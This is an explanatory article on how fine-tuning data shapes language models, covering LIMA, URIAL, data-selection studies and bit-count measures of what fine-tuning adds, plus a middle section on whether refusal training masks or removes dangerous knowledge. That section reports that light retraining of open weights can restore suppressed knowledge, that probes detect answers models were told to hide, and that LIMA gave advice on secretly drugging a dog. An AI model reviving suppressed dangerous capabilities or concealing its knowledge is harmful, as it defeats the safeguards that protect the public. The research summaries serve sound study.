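# Data quality in fine-tuning and the suppression of unwanted knowledge in language models

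## How training gives a model its knowledge and its behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Programmers train a model by running it over an enormous body of text, then over much smaller sets of prepared examples, and adjusting the numbers inside it as they go. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, history or programming comes from the large body of text, while most of its behaviour, including answering questions and declining certain requests, comes from the prepared examples.

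Two claims rest on the idea that a model gets its knowledge from bulk text and its behaviour from a small set of examples used later in training. The first is that the quality of the later examples matters more than the quality of the bulk text. The second is that a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, and that someone with the right means can extract it. Both claims are plausible but too vague to test, and making them precise requires some knowledge of how training works.

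### Tokens, weights and prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 1,000-token document is a page or two long.

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the model multiplies and adds to turn input tokens into a prediction. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Everything the model has learned is stored in these numbers, and there is no separate database of facts that a developer could delete from.

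Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Training compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaged over a text of N tokens, the penalty is the next-token loss:

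$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a little, and repeats with the next batch. No step explicitly teaches facts or skills, but weights that reliably predict "Paris" encode a piece of geography in some form, and weights that predict the next line of a working program encode something about programming.

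### One model, stage by stage

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, published its Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025 with all the data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step. The table follows the 32-billion-weight Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

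| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The best web text, with synthetic mathematics, code, questions and instructions | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with full responses to imitate | 2.25 million examples, two passes |
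| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs, one pass |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic way to score a response | About 105,000 prompts |

Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. For the web portion, the team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed spam, adult pages, garbled text and languages other than English, then duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. An automatic classifier graded these for quality, and the team repeated some of the best pages up to seven times. Nobody tried to check the whole collection by hand, which would be impossible at this size.

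These first stages produce a base model, which continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because questions on the web often appear in lists.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on a model for mathematics and search, defines midtraining as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". The model still learns to predict the next token, but from data chosen to build particular skills. In Olmo's case, roughly a fifth of the tokens were synthetic mathematics, a fifth were code, and 14% were questions with answers. Mathematics, which the developers had targeted, improved greatly, with the average score on their tests rising from 48.4 to 69.7. The score on multiple-choice science questions, which rely more on stored knowledge, rose only from 72.3 to 75.6. The amount of data used at this stage varies considerably between developers, and ZGCM-1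 used about 600 billion tokens. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a model called Zamba-v1 whose late phase mixed 40% high-quality data into ordinary pretraining text.

Midtraining complicates the contrast between bulk text and chosen examples. Olmo's midtraining mix contained over a million documents from an earlier instruction-tuning set, so the "base" model had seen many demonstrations of how an assistant behaves before anyone fine-tuned it. If a recent base model behaves well after fine-tuning on a few examples, an experimenter may credit those examples with behaviour it learned in midtraining.

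Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Each example is a prompt followed by a response, and the model learns to produce the response. Over 40% of Olmo's examples deal with mathematics and science, and another 30% with code. About 86,000 examples, or under 4%, deal with safety, and some of these teach the model to decline. Only 290 prompts concern the model's own identity. Other language models wrote many of the responses, and the team filtered them, for example by running generated code against test cases.

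For all the difference in material, the loss is the same. A prompt and its response are simply a text, and the model predicts its tokens one after another. Developers commonly count only the response, so if R is the set of positions in the response, the formula becomes

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss, averaged over only the response tokens. Ettinger's team ran it in the same software as pretraining. The restriction to the response is optional. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes runs that mixed midtraining examples into the last part of pretraining and applied the loss to every token, including those in the prompts.

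Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also argue that the two stages share their optimisation dynamics but differ critically in the scale of the data. They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, Olmo's predecessor, at each layer, or successive step in the model's computation. The similarity score between the 32-billion-weight versions, which has a maximum of 1, stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and dropped to about 0.94 at the last. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model turns its knowledge into output, though a similarity score is indirect evidence about knowledge.

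Preference training uses pairs of responses, and the method here, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Ettinger's team took the better responses from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and the worse ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. When they trained a 7-billion-weight development version only to imitate the better responses, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the same responses paired with worse ones instead raised the score to 72.9. Whether an example is good data therefore depends on the example itself, what the model can already do, and how training uses the example.

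In reinforcement learning there is no response to imitate. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a program scores them by comparing a mathematical answer with the reference, running code against tests, or, for open-ended chat, asking another model for a grade. Each response then receives an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

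Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The curated data consists of the prompts and the checks, while the model generates the text.

The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-context stage took 47 days. Post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning and everything after it, took nine days, and much of that time went to repeated trial runs.

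### The dilution argument

These proportions suggest a reason why fine-tuning data should need more care. Suppose a developer pretrains on 15 trillion tokens, as the makers of K2-V2, an open 70-billion-weight model, did, and one document of 1,000 tokens is badly wrong. The document's share of the text is

1,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 15,000,000,000,

or one part in 15 billion. Now suppose the developer fine-tunes on 1,000 examples and one of them is just as bad. Its share is one part in a thousand, 15 million times as large. Pretraining also passes over most of its text about once, whereas fine-tuning on a small set usually makes several passes, and the bad example comes round on each.

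The loss is an average over the batch, so a document affects the weights roughly in proportion to its share of the batch. Olmo's larger model trained on batches of 8 million tokens, so a 1,000-token document made up one part in 8,000 of a single update, out of nearly 700,000 updates. In a fine-tuning run on 1,000 examples with batches of 50, one bad example makes up a fiftieth of one update in every twenty, and this repeats on each pass through the data.

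This intuition underlies the claim about fine-tuning quality, but it still needs to be tested. The arithmetic compares shares of the training data, and an example's effect need not be proportional to its share. Errors on the web are usually repeated, and a misconception that appears on a million pages is not diluted, which is one reason Ettinger's team put so much effort into filtering. Good documents are diluted as much as bad ones. Not all fine-tuning sets are tiny, either. One bad example among Olmo's 2.25 million has a share about 2,400 times that of one bad document in its pretraining text, which is a large ratio but far below 15 million. This kind of calculation also cannot show whether a model will be unaffected by a flawed example, copy it, or extend it to cases the example didn't cover.

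### How dangerous knowledge gets in

Dilution offers little protection against dangerous knowledge, because such knowledge is spread through ordinary material rather than concentrated in a few bad documents. Texts on programming, microbiology and chemistry, which developers want in the training data, contain knowledge that could help someone attack a computer network or misuse a pathogen. When Ettinger's team searched for the mix of web topics that gave the best test scores, the search sharply raised the share of science, mathematics, technology and software development. Filters against spam and pornography leave sound virology papers in the data.

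Much of this material also has legitimate uses. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of virology, which is needed to develop vaccines but can also help someone make a pathogen. They add that a model might reassemble a dangerous capability from harmless facts that nobody thought to remove.

A chess experiment shows that a model can learn much of a skill from related data without seeing any examples of the skill itself. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models only on games in which no check ever occurs, then tested them on positions with the king in check. When ranking the legal replies, these models put the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training. They were worse at telling legal replies from illegal ones,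 so they had not learned the whole skill. Chess also favours this kind of learning because the pieces move by the same rules in every game, whereas a particular laboratory detail may not follow from anything else in the training data. Even so, anyone who filters training data to remove knowledge, as Rathi and Radford (2026) tried with medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, has to account for what a model can still learn from the data that remains.

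### Weights, behaviour and product

When someone says that a model "can't" help with a dangerous task, they may be referring to its weights, its behaviour or the product built around it. The weights may not contain the information. Refusal training may have taught the model to decline, so that it tends to do so when a user asks. The product may also block the request or the reply, often with separate programs that screen both. A user who sees a polite refusal cannot tell which of these produced it.

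The differences between a model's knowledge, its trained behaviour and the company's screening programs matter once the weights are public. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the screening programs and can train it further to change its behaviour. They still have whatever knowledge the weights hold. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly divide safety measures into controls on the training data, the weights and the deployed system. They put refusal training and attempts to erase knowledge in the second group because both work by changing the weights. But the two have different aims, and a change to the weights that alters what a model says may not change what it knows.

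Behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether a model has knowledge, because a model hiding an answer and one that never had it can give the same wrong output (Dingeto, 2026, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*). Dingeto instructed eight open models to answer multiple-choice questions falsely and looked for the correct option in their internal activity. His method found it with an accuracy of 70–87%, compared with 28–40% on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer and 25% for guessing. So a model can contain detectable information about the correct answer even when its output is false. Dingeto acknowledges that a model can be trained specifically to defeat the method.

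### Masking and removal

Masking stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, while removal erases it from the model. The two can look identical in conversation but should differ when the model is trained on the subject again. A model whose knowledge was masked should recover it after a small amount of training, while one whose knowledge was removed should relearn it at about the pace of a similar model that never had it.

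Marosi and Antal measured how quickly models relearn a removed skill. They took chess models that had learned to answer check, removed the skill by several methods, and then resumed training with the missing material. Models that had never received that material needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to reach the same level than models that had lost the skill, although both started from the same score. In models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the chosen material, it largely returned within 12 steps of further training on other chess positions. By this measure, gradient ascent had masked the skill rather than removed it, regardless of the models' scores.

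A model's relearning speed has to be compared with the learning speed of a similar model that was never taught the skill, not of one starting from random weights. At their most advanced stage, chess models that had never been taught the skill learned it with 0.1–0.8% of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needed, or 3–7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. This was mostly because they had already improved at chess in general. "Almost from nothing" therefore only loosely describes how a capable model learns a new skill, and relearning speed is a matter of degree.

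Other authors distinguish removal from suppression differently. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, classifies methods by which of the two they are designed to achieve, but a method designed to remove knowledge may only mask it. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger brings it out while the weights stay unchanged. He grants that light fine-tuning can still restore the knowledge in a model that meets this criterion. His criterion may be the relevant one for a model that the public can use only through a company's website and cannot retrain, but for a model that anyone can download, the test that matters is the harder one of whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

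## LIMA: fine-tuning on a thousand chosen examples

In May 2023, a team from Meta AI and three universities tested how little fine-tuning a base model needs to work as an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on exactly 1,000 examples, when some developers were using millions. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. LIMA, which is also the name of the resulting model, stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means getting a model to answer in the way users want.

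The team proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in many formats, such as a careful answer, a joke or a list of further questions. On this view, fine-tuning teaches the model to use one of these formats and adds almost no knowledge, so a small set of examples should be enough. LIMA tested that prediction, but success could support the hypothesis only indirectly, because a small set might produce good answers even if larger sets also taught new skills.

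### Choosing the examples

The team took 750 of the examples from websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400, half of them from its science and technology sites. Another 200 came from wikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, and 150 came from a Reddit forum where people write stories based on a given premise. The team wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, lightly editing some of those 50.

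The researchers chose highly rated Stack Exchange questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The most popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the researchers picked the Reddit examples by hand. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. The finished set had a wide variety of prompts, with responses that mostly read like the work of one helpful assistant.

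The training set came to about 750,000 tokens. Training ran for 15 passes in batches of 32, and the team picked a version from between the fifth and tenth pass, or after roughly 160 to 310 updates. They had to pick it by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, because perplexity, the usual measure, was misleading. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, and lower is normally better. But LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse as training went on, while the quality of its responses improved.

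### Comparisons with other models

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts. For each prompt, they saw two responses and marked one or neither as significantly better. The other models were DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback; Bard, Claude and GPT-4, then the leading chatbots of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI; and Alpaca 65B. Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA base as LIMA, but DaVinci003 had written the responses in its 52,000 fine-tuning examples.

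Zhou's team reported that LIMA's response was equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. The online critique *MetaAI*, subtitled "less is less for alignment", objected that these figures combine ties with wins. The table separates wins from ties, and its last column gives the critic's estimate of how often people would choose LIMA if they had to pick one response, assuming preferences follow a bell curve.

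| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other better | LIMA's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

LIMA clearly lost to GPT-4 and Claude and narrowly beat DaVinci003, but those models had different pretraining, so these results show little about the effect of fine-tuning. Only Alpaca had the same base model as LIMA. LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 chosen examples, beat it by two to one, although Alpaca's training set was 52 times as large. This is good evidence that careful examples can outdo a much larger number of careless ones, but weaker evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from.

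The critic also complained that the team had run no standard benchmarks. Commenters replied that human judgement may be the better test, since benchmark questions leak into training data, and that alignment training rarely improves the abilities measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. But if fine-tuning adds almost no knowledge, LIMA's MMLU score should have stayed close to the base model's, and publishing that score would have supported the hypothesis more directly than any preference study.

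In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a newer 7-billion-weight model, Llama-2, on the LIMA examples. Its average score on several tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 53.1% to 55.9%. The researchers assumed that the model's factual knowledge had not changed, and attributed such gains to the model following the task better.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) gives a stronger reason to distrust preference scores. The paper compares two copies of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The second was far more accurate at mathematics, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the mathematics questions more often, even though many of them were wrong. If the judge rewards a pleasing style, preference scores will make any fine-tuning that teaches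 style look sufficient.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues varied the data while keeping the training settings fixed. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on at least 2,000 examples each time, because using that many made training more stable. ChatGPT then graded each response for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of data quality, LIMA compared a model fine-tuned on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with one fine-tuned on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. Because the filters selected for votes, length and style together, the experiment cannot show which of these helped.

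To test the effect of diversity, the LIMA researchers compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on the same number of wikiHow articles, which are also good but all respond to "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

For quantity, they kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set until it was 16 times its original size. The scores stayed flat.

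The grading instructions affect how much we can conclude from this flat line. ChatGPT was to give the top grade only to responses that made their structure explicit with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can quickly learn to format its responses this way, and further gains in accuracy or reasoning might barely change its score.

### Thirty dialogues and thirteen refusals

All 1,000 examples were single exchanges, so LIMA's fine-tuning included no follow-up questions. The model could hold a conversation to some extent, but in 6 of 10 test chats it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The team then added 30 dialogues to the examples and fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. The share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

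Six examples with demanding formats, such as a product page with set headings, had a similar effect. After training on them, the model could write a marketing plan that followed a given outline, although no example contained a marketing plan. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, so these results fit the idea that fine-tuning brings out abilities the base model already has.

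Safety improved less reliably. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples paired an offensive or harmful request with a response that declined some or all of it and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but offered dosing advice to a user who described a plan to secretly drug a neighbour's noisy dog. The team found that it tended to fail when the bad intent was implicit.

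The LIMA researchers did not test a version without the 13 examples, so nobody can tell how much those examples contributed to the 80%. The critic pointed out that they also didn't give the 30 prompts to any other model, and argued that no small set of good examples can rule out harmful behaviour, because a deceptive character would have given the same good answers. A commenter replied that ruling out harmful behaviour was never part of the hypothesis. The two were using "alignment" in different senses, since a model that usually answers well may still be unsafe when people try to misuse it.

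### Three examples in the prompt

If a thousand examples only select a format, perhaps a model needs no fine-tuning at all. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words, then tried doing without fine-tuning.

They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. Then they went through the response one token at a time. At each position they gave the base model the question q and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. If o_t is that token, its rank is

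$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{v : P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}$$

The rank is one plus the number of tokens that the base model rated more likely than the one the tuned model chose. In an answer about who created Superman, the tuned model followed "two American comic book" with "artists". The base model put "writers" first, at 58%, and "artists" third, at 13%, so the rank is 3.

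Across 1,000 prompts, the base version of Llama-2 7B ranked the token chosen by the tuned version first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In the three pairs of models Lin's team examined, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and refusal words, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The base and tuned versions differed most at the start of a response.

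The method makes the base model look better than it is, so this result supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. The base model predicts each token from the tuned model's response up to that point, and continuing a good answer is easier than starting one. A few tokens can also determine everything that follows. Whether a response opens with "I cannot" or "Here are" may depend on a single early choice, so changing 5% of tokens can still determine whether the model refuses or helps.

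Lin's team then wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens and called the method URIAL. The prompt contains general instructions and three questions with sample answers, one of which declines a request for help with violence. The base model reads the prompt before each new question, and its weights never change. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses on a five-point scale. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. The smaller Llama-2 scored slightly lower than its fine-tuned version, 4.33 against 4.47. But its safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with URIAL, which suggests that the base model could already produce a refusal after seeing an example.

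URIAL did less well on a harder test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues followed *Long Is More* with *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), which tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded from 1 to 10. Llama-3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after its developer's full post-training. For GPT-4, the scores were 6.50 and 8.99. Most of the shortfall came in the second turn, and adding follow-up questions to the examples recovered part of it.

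Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings for generating text. When a Mistral base model always chose the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, it scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The score without examples makes URIAL's three examples less impressive, but it strengthens the case that base models can already follow instructions.

The same team found that the example answers in a prompt had to fit their questions as well as have the right format. Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six good examples. When the team moved each answer to the wrong question but kept the style and wording intact, the score fell to 2.13. Examples in fine-tuning may work differently.

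### What makes an example good

LIMA's creators relied on votes, filters and their own judgement, which other developers cannot easily copy. Several teams have since tried to replace this with something measurable. One of the prompts in URIAL, "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?", shows what such a measure has to detect. A poor training answer might be:

> Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal, biomass.

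A better one might be:

The most common renewable sources are solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and biomass. Solar panels turn sunlight into electricity, and wind turbines do the same with moving air. Hydropower uses falling or flowing water, usually at a dam. Geothermal plants draw on heat from underground, and biomass plants burn wood, crop waste or other plant matter. Solar and wind output changes with the weather, so grids that rely on them also need storage or a backup supply.

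Both answers are correct, and a capable base model probably already has all of this information. The second shows how to explain it. A model trained on a thousand answers like the first would learn to reply with bare lists. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison using examples in the prompt. Llama-2 7B averaged 3.18 out of 5 with plain answers as examples, and 4.33 with restyled answers and written instructions.

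A check for correctness would not distinguish between these two answers, but it does remove bad data. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on these beat one trained on the full set. In a human comparison on 160 prompts, it won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain did not come only from using fewer examples.

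On MMLU, however, the 7-billion-weight model trained on all the data scored 40.9%, against 38.8% for the one trained on the filtered data. The filter had also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole set, and the model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage in coding. Rating examples one by one can't show whether the remaining set still covers every subject. Within the filtered data, the model trained on 9,000 examples beat those trained on 3,000 and 6,000, so LIMA's finding that adding examples brought no improvement does not always hold.

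Choosing examples by length is much cruder, but it worked surprisingly well. *Long Is More* (Zhao and colleagues) fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's examples and lost 28%. Most of the long responses had received an accuracy score of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

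A bias toward long answers does not appear to explain the judge's preference, because the two models wrote responses of similar length. Forcing models trained on the full Alpaca set or on its highest-rated examples to write more did not close the gap. People told to ignore length also preferred the longest-examples model to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. On the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, however, LIMA's examples stayed ahead of the longest examples. The gain was larger when GPT-3.5 rewrote the long responses for detail and structure, with instructions to preserve their content. GPT-4 then preferred the result to LIMA 60% to 20%, averaged over three base models.

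An answer's length doesn't show whether it is correct. Changing "geothermal plants" to "gas plants" in the better answer above would make it wrong but no shorter.

The effect of prompt difficulty is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues compared SkillMix, whose prompts each combine several randomly chosen skills, with an older dataset, Evol-Instruct. SkillMix gave better results at every dataset size they tried, and the Mistral model kept improving with up to 4,000 SkillMix examples. But SkillMix's design makes prompts both harder and more varied, so the better results can't be attributed to either property alone.

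Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four measures under equal conditions. These were total length, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, the rarity of the response's words, and the response ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

Ranking examples by r gives the same order as ranking them by the answer's share of the example, r/(1 + r). Counted in words, r is about 0.6 for the poor answer about renewable energy and about 6.4 for the better one.

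For each measure, the researchers sorted two large datasets, divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With two base models, this made 48 training runs. The response ratio was the most consistent predictor of low perplexity on held-out examples. Much of the apparent benefit of similarity in meaning disappeared when the researchers removed examples with high ratios, while removing examples with high similarity barely affected the results for the ratio.

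The experiment mostly shows that models learn little from one-word labels. In one of the datasets, the typical answer was 9 tokens long in the high-ratio group and a single token, such as "Yes", in the other groups, whereas LIMA's answers ran to hundreds of tokens. Models also learn mainly from the response during fine-tuning, so at an equal total length the high-ratio group contained more to learn from. The clearest differences were in perplexity, which had misled LIMA's creators, while the scores that Claude Sonnet 5 gave to the models' answers overlapped heavily. Each run used a single random seed.

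In LIMA's own data, a higher ratio of response length to prompt length did not produce a better model. The wikiHow examples averaged 1,811 response tokens and 12 prompt tokens, a ratio of about 150, compared with about 4.5 for the Stack Exchange science examples. In the diversity experiment, the model trained on wikiHow scored lower than the one trained on Stack Exchange, probably because the 2,000 wikiHow prompts were all the same kind of question.

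## How much information fine-tuning adds

Zhou's team claimed that fine-tuning adds almost no knowledge, but nobody can test that without a way to measure the amount added. Supporters have variously cited how few examples fine-tuning needs, how few weights it has to change, and how well a prompt can do without changing any weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts these arguments on a single scale, the number of bits of information someone has to add to a model for it to reach a given score on a task.

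### The shortest program that reaches a score

They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and S(x, y) is 1 if the answer y solves the problem x and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a program P is its average over inputs drawn from p:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x))]$$

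Here P(x) is the program's output for the input x, and 𝔼 stands for the average. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of word problems on its own would have to contain enough English to read them and enough arithmetic to answer them, so it would probably be very long. With a trained language model to call on, it could be much shorter. If θ stands for the model's weights and P_θ for a program that can use them, the conditional complexity is

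$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The weights do not count toward the program's length. The information that the model holds about the task is the number of bits it saves:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the shortest program for a task takes a billion bits without the model and 5,000 bits with it. The model then holds 999,995,000 bits of information about the task, and adapting it requires only 5,000 more. The reduction in program length can't be negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights by more than a constant, because a program could include that description.

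In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low, even at a high target score. Vergara-Browne's team found no principled cut-offs for "high" and "low", so they set none and plotted program length against score.

### Three ways to write a short program

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every task. But any program that reaches the target is at least as long as the shortest one that does, so each of the team's figures is an upper bound. The team looked for short programs of three kinds.

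The first kind of program contains compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. It compresses the examples with arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions to store a token in about −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6. This is the next-token loss with a base-2 logarithm, so text that the model already predicts well takes almost no space.

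Other programs contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The best-known method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, the thinnest LoRA adapter has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 131,072 bits.

The remaining programs carry a compressed prompt, with either sample answers alone or sample answers and written instructions, as in URIAL.

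The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus its data or adapter file. Standard Python libraries don't count toward the length, and neither does the work of finding the program. For instance, the team trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 examples but counted only the finished adapter. The measure shows how much information must be added to a model for it to reach a given score, which may be far less than the data or computing time needed to find that information.

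### From bytes to gigabytes

The team tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo 3. They used versions from the end of the first pretraining stage, so midtraining cannot account for the scores. The tasks were English-to-French translation, GSM8K (a set of grade-school math word problems), and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys rules such as "do not use commas".

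| Model and task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 on the BLEU scale, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3, mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

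Without adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% in mathematics. The largest reached 72.2% with 4,358 bits, but 2,952 of those are overhead, the size of a script that simply passes each question to the model. The improvement therefore took about 1,400 bits, or 176 bytes, roughly one long sentence of plain text. That is too little to teach arithmetic. The added bits probably contain instructions to work through the problem and present the answer in a certain way. If so, the starting score was low partly because the model lacked those instructions.

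Gaining the next 6 points required a program 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not substantially improve on 78.4%. In general, prompts worked best among the shortest programs, compressed data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

The figure of 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 is probably a large overestimate. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take 48 billion bits, so this program appears to contain a fine-tuned copy of the model. But the team made that copy by fine-tuning on their mathematics examples, which take only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the examples and repeated the training should get about the same score and be less than a thousandth as long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this argument against an earlier method that compresses the effects of fine-tuning to one bit per weight, but it applies equally to their own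 figure.

They then compared these models with the finished, post-trained versions. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The team concludes that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training reduces the information needed to reach it. But the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which the team acknowledges could partly explain the effect. The finished SmolLM3 had also gone through midtraining on 3.2 trillion tokens and post-training on 37.5 billion more. The short programs therefore show that the finished weights hold the ability, but not at which stage the model acquired it.

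### The case against "superficial"

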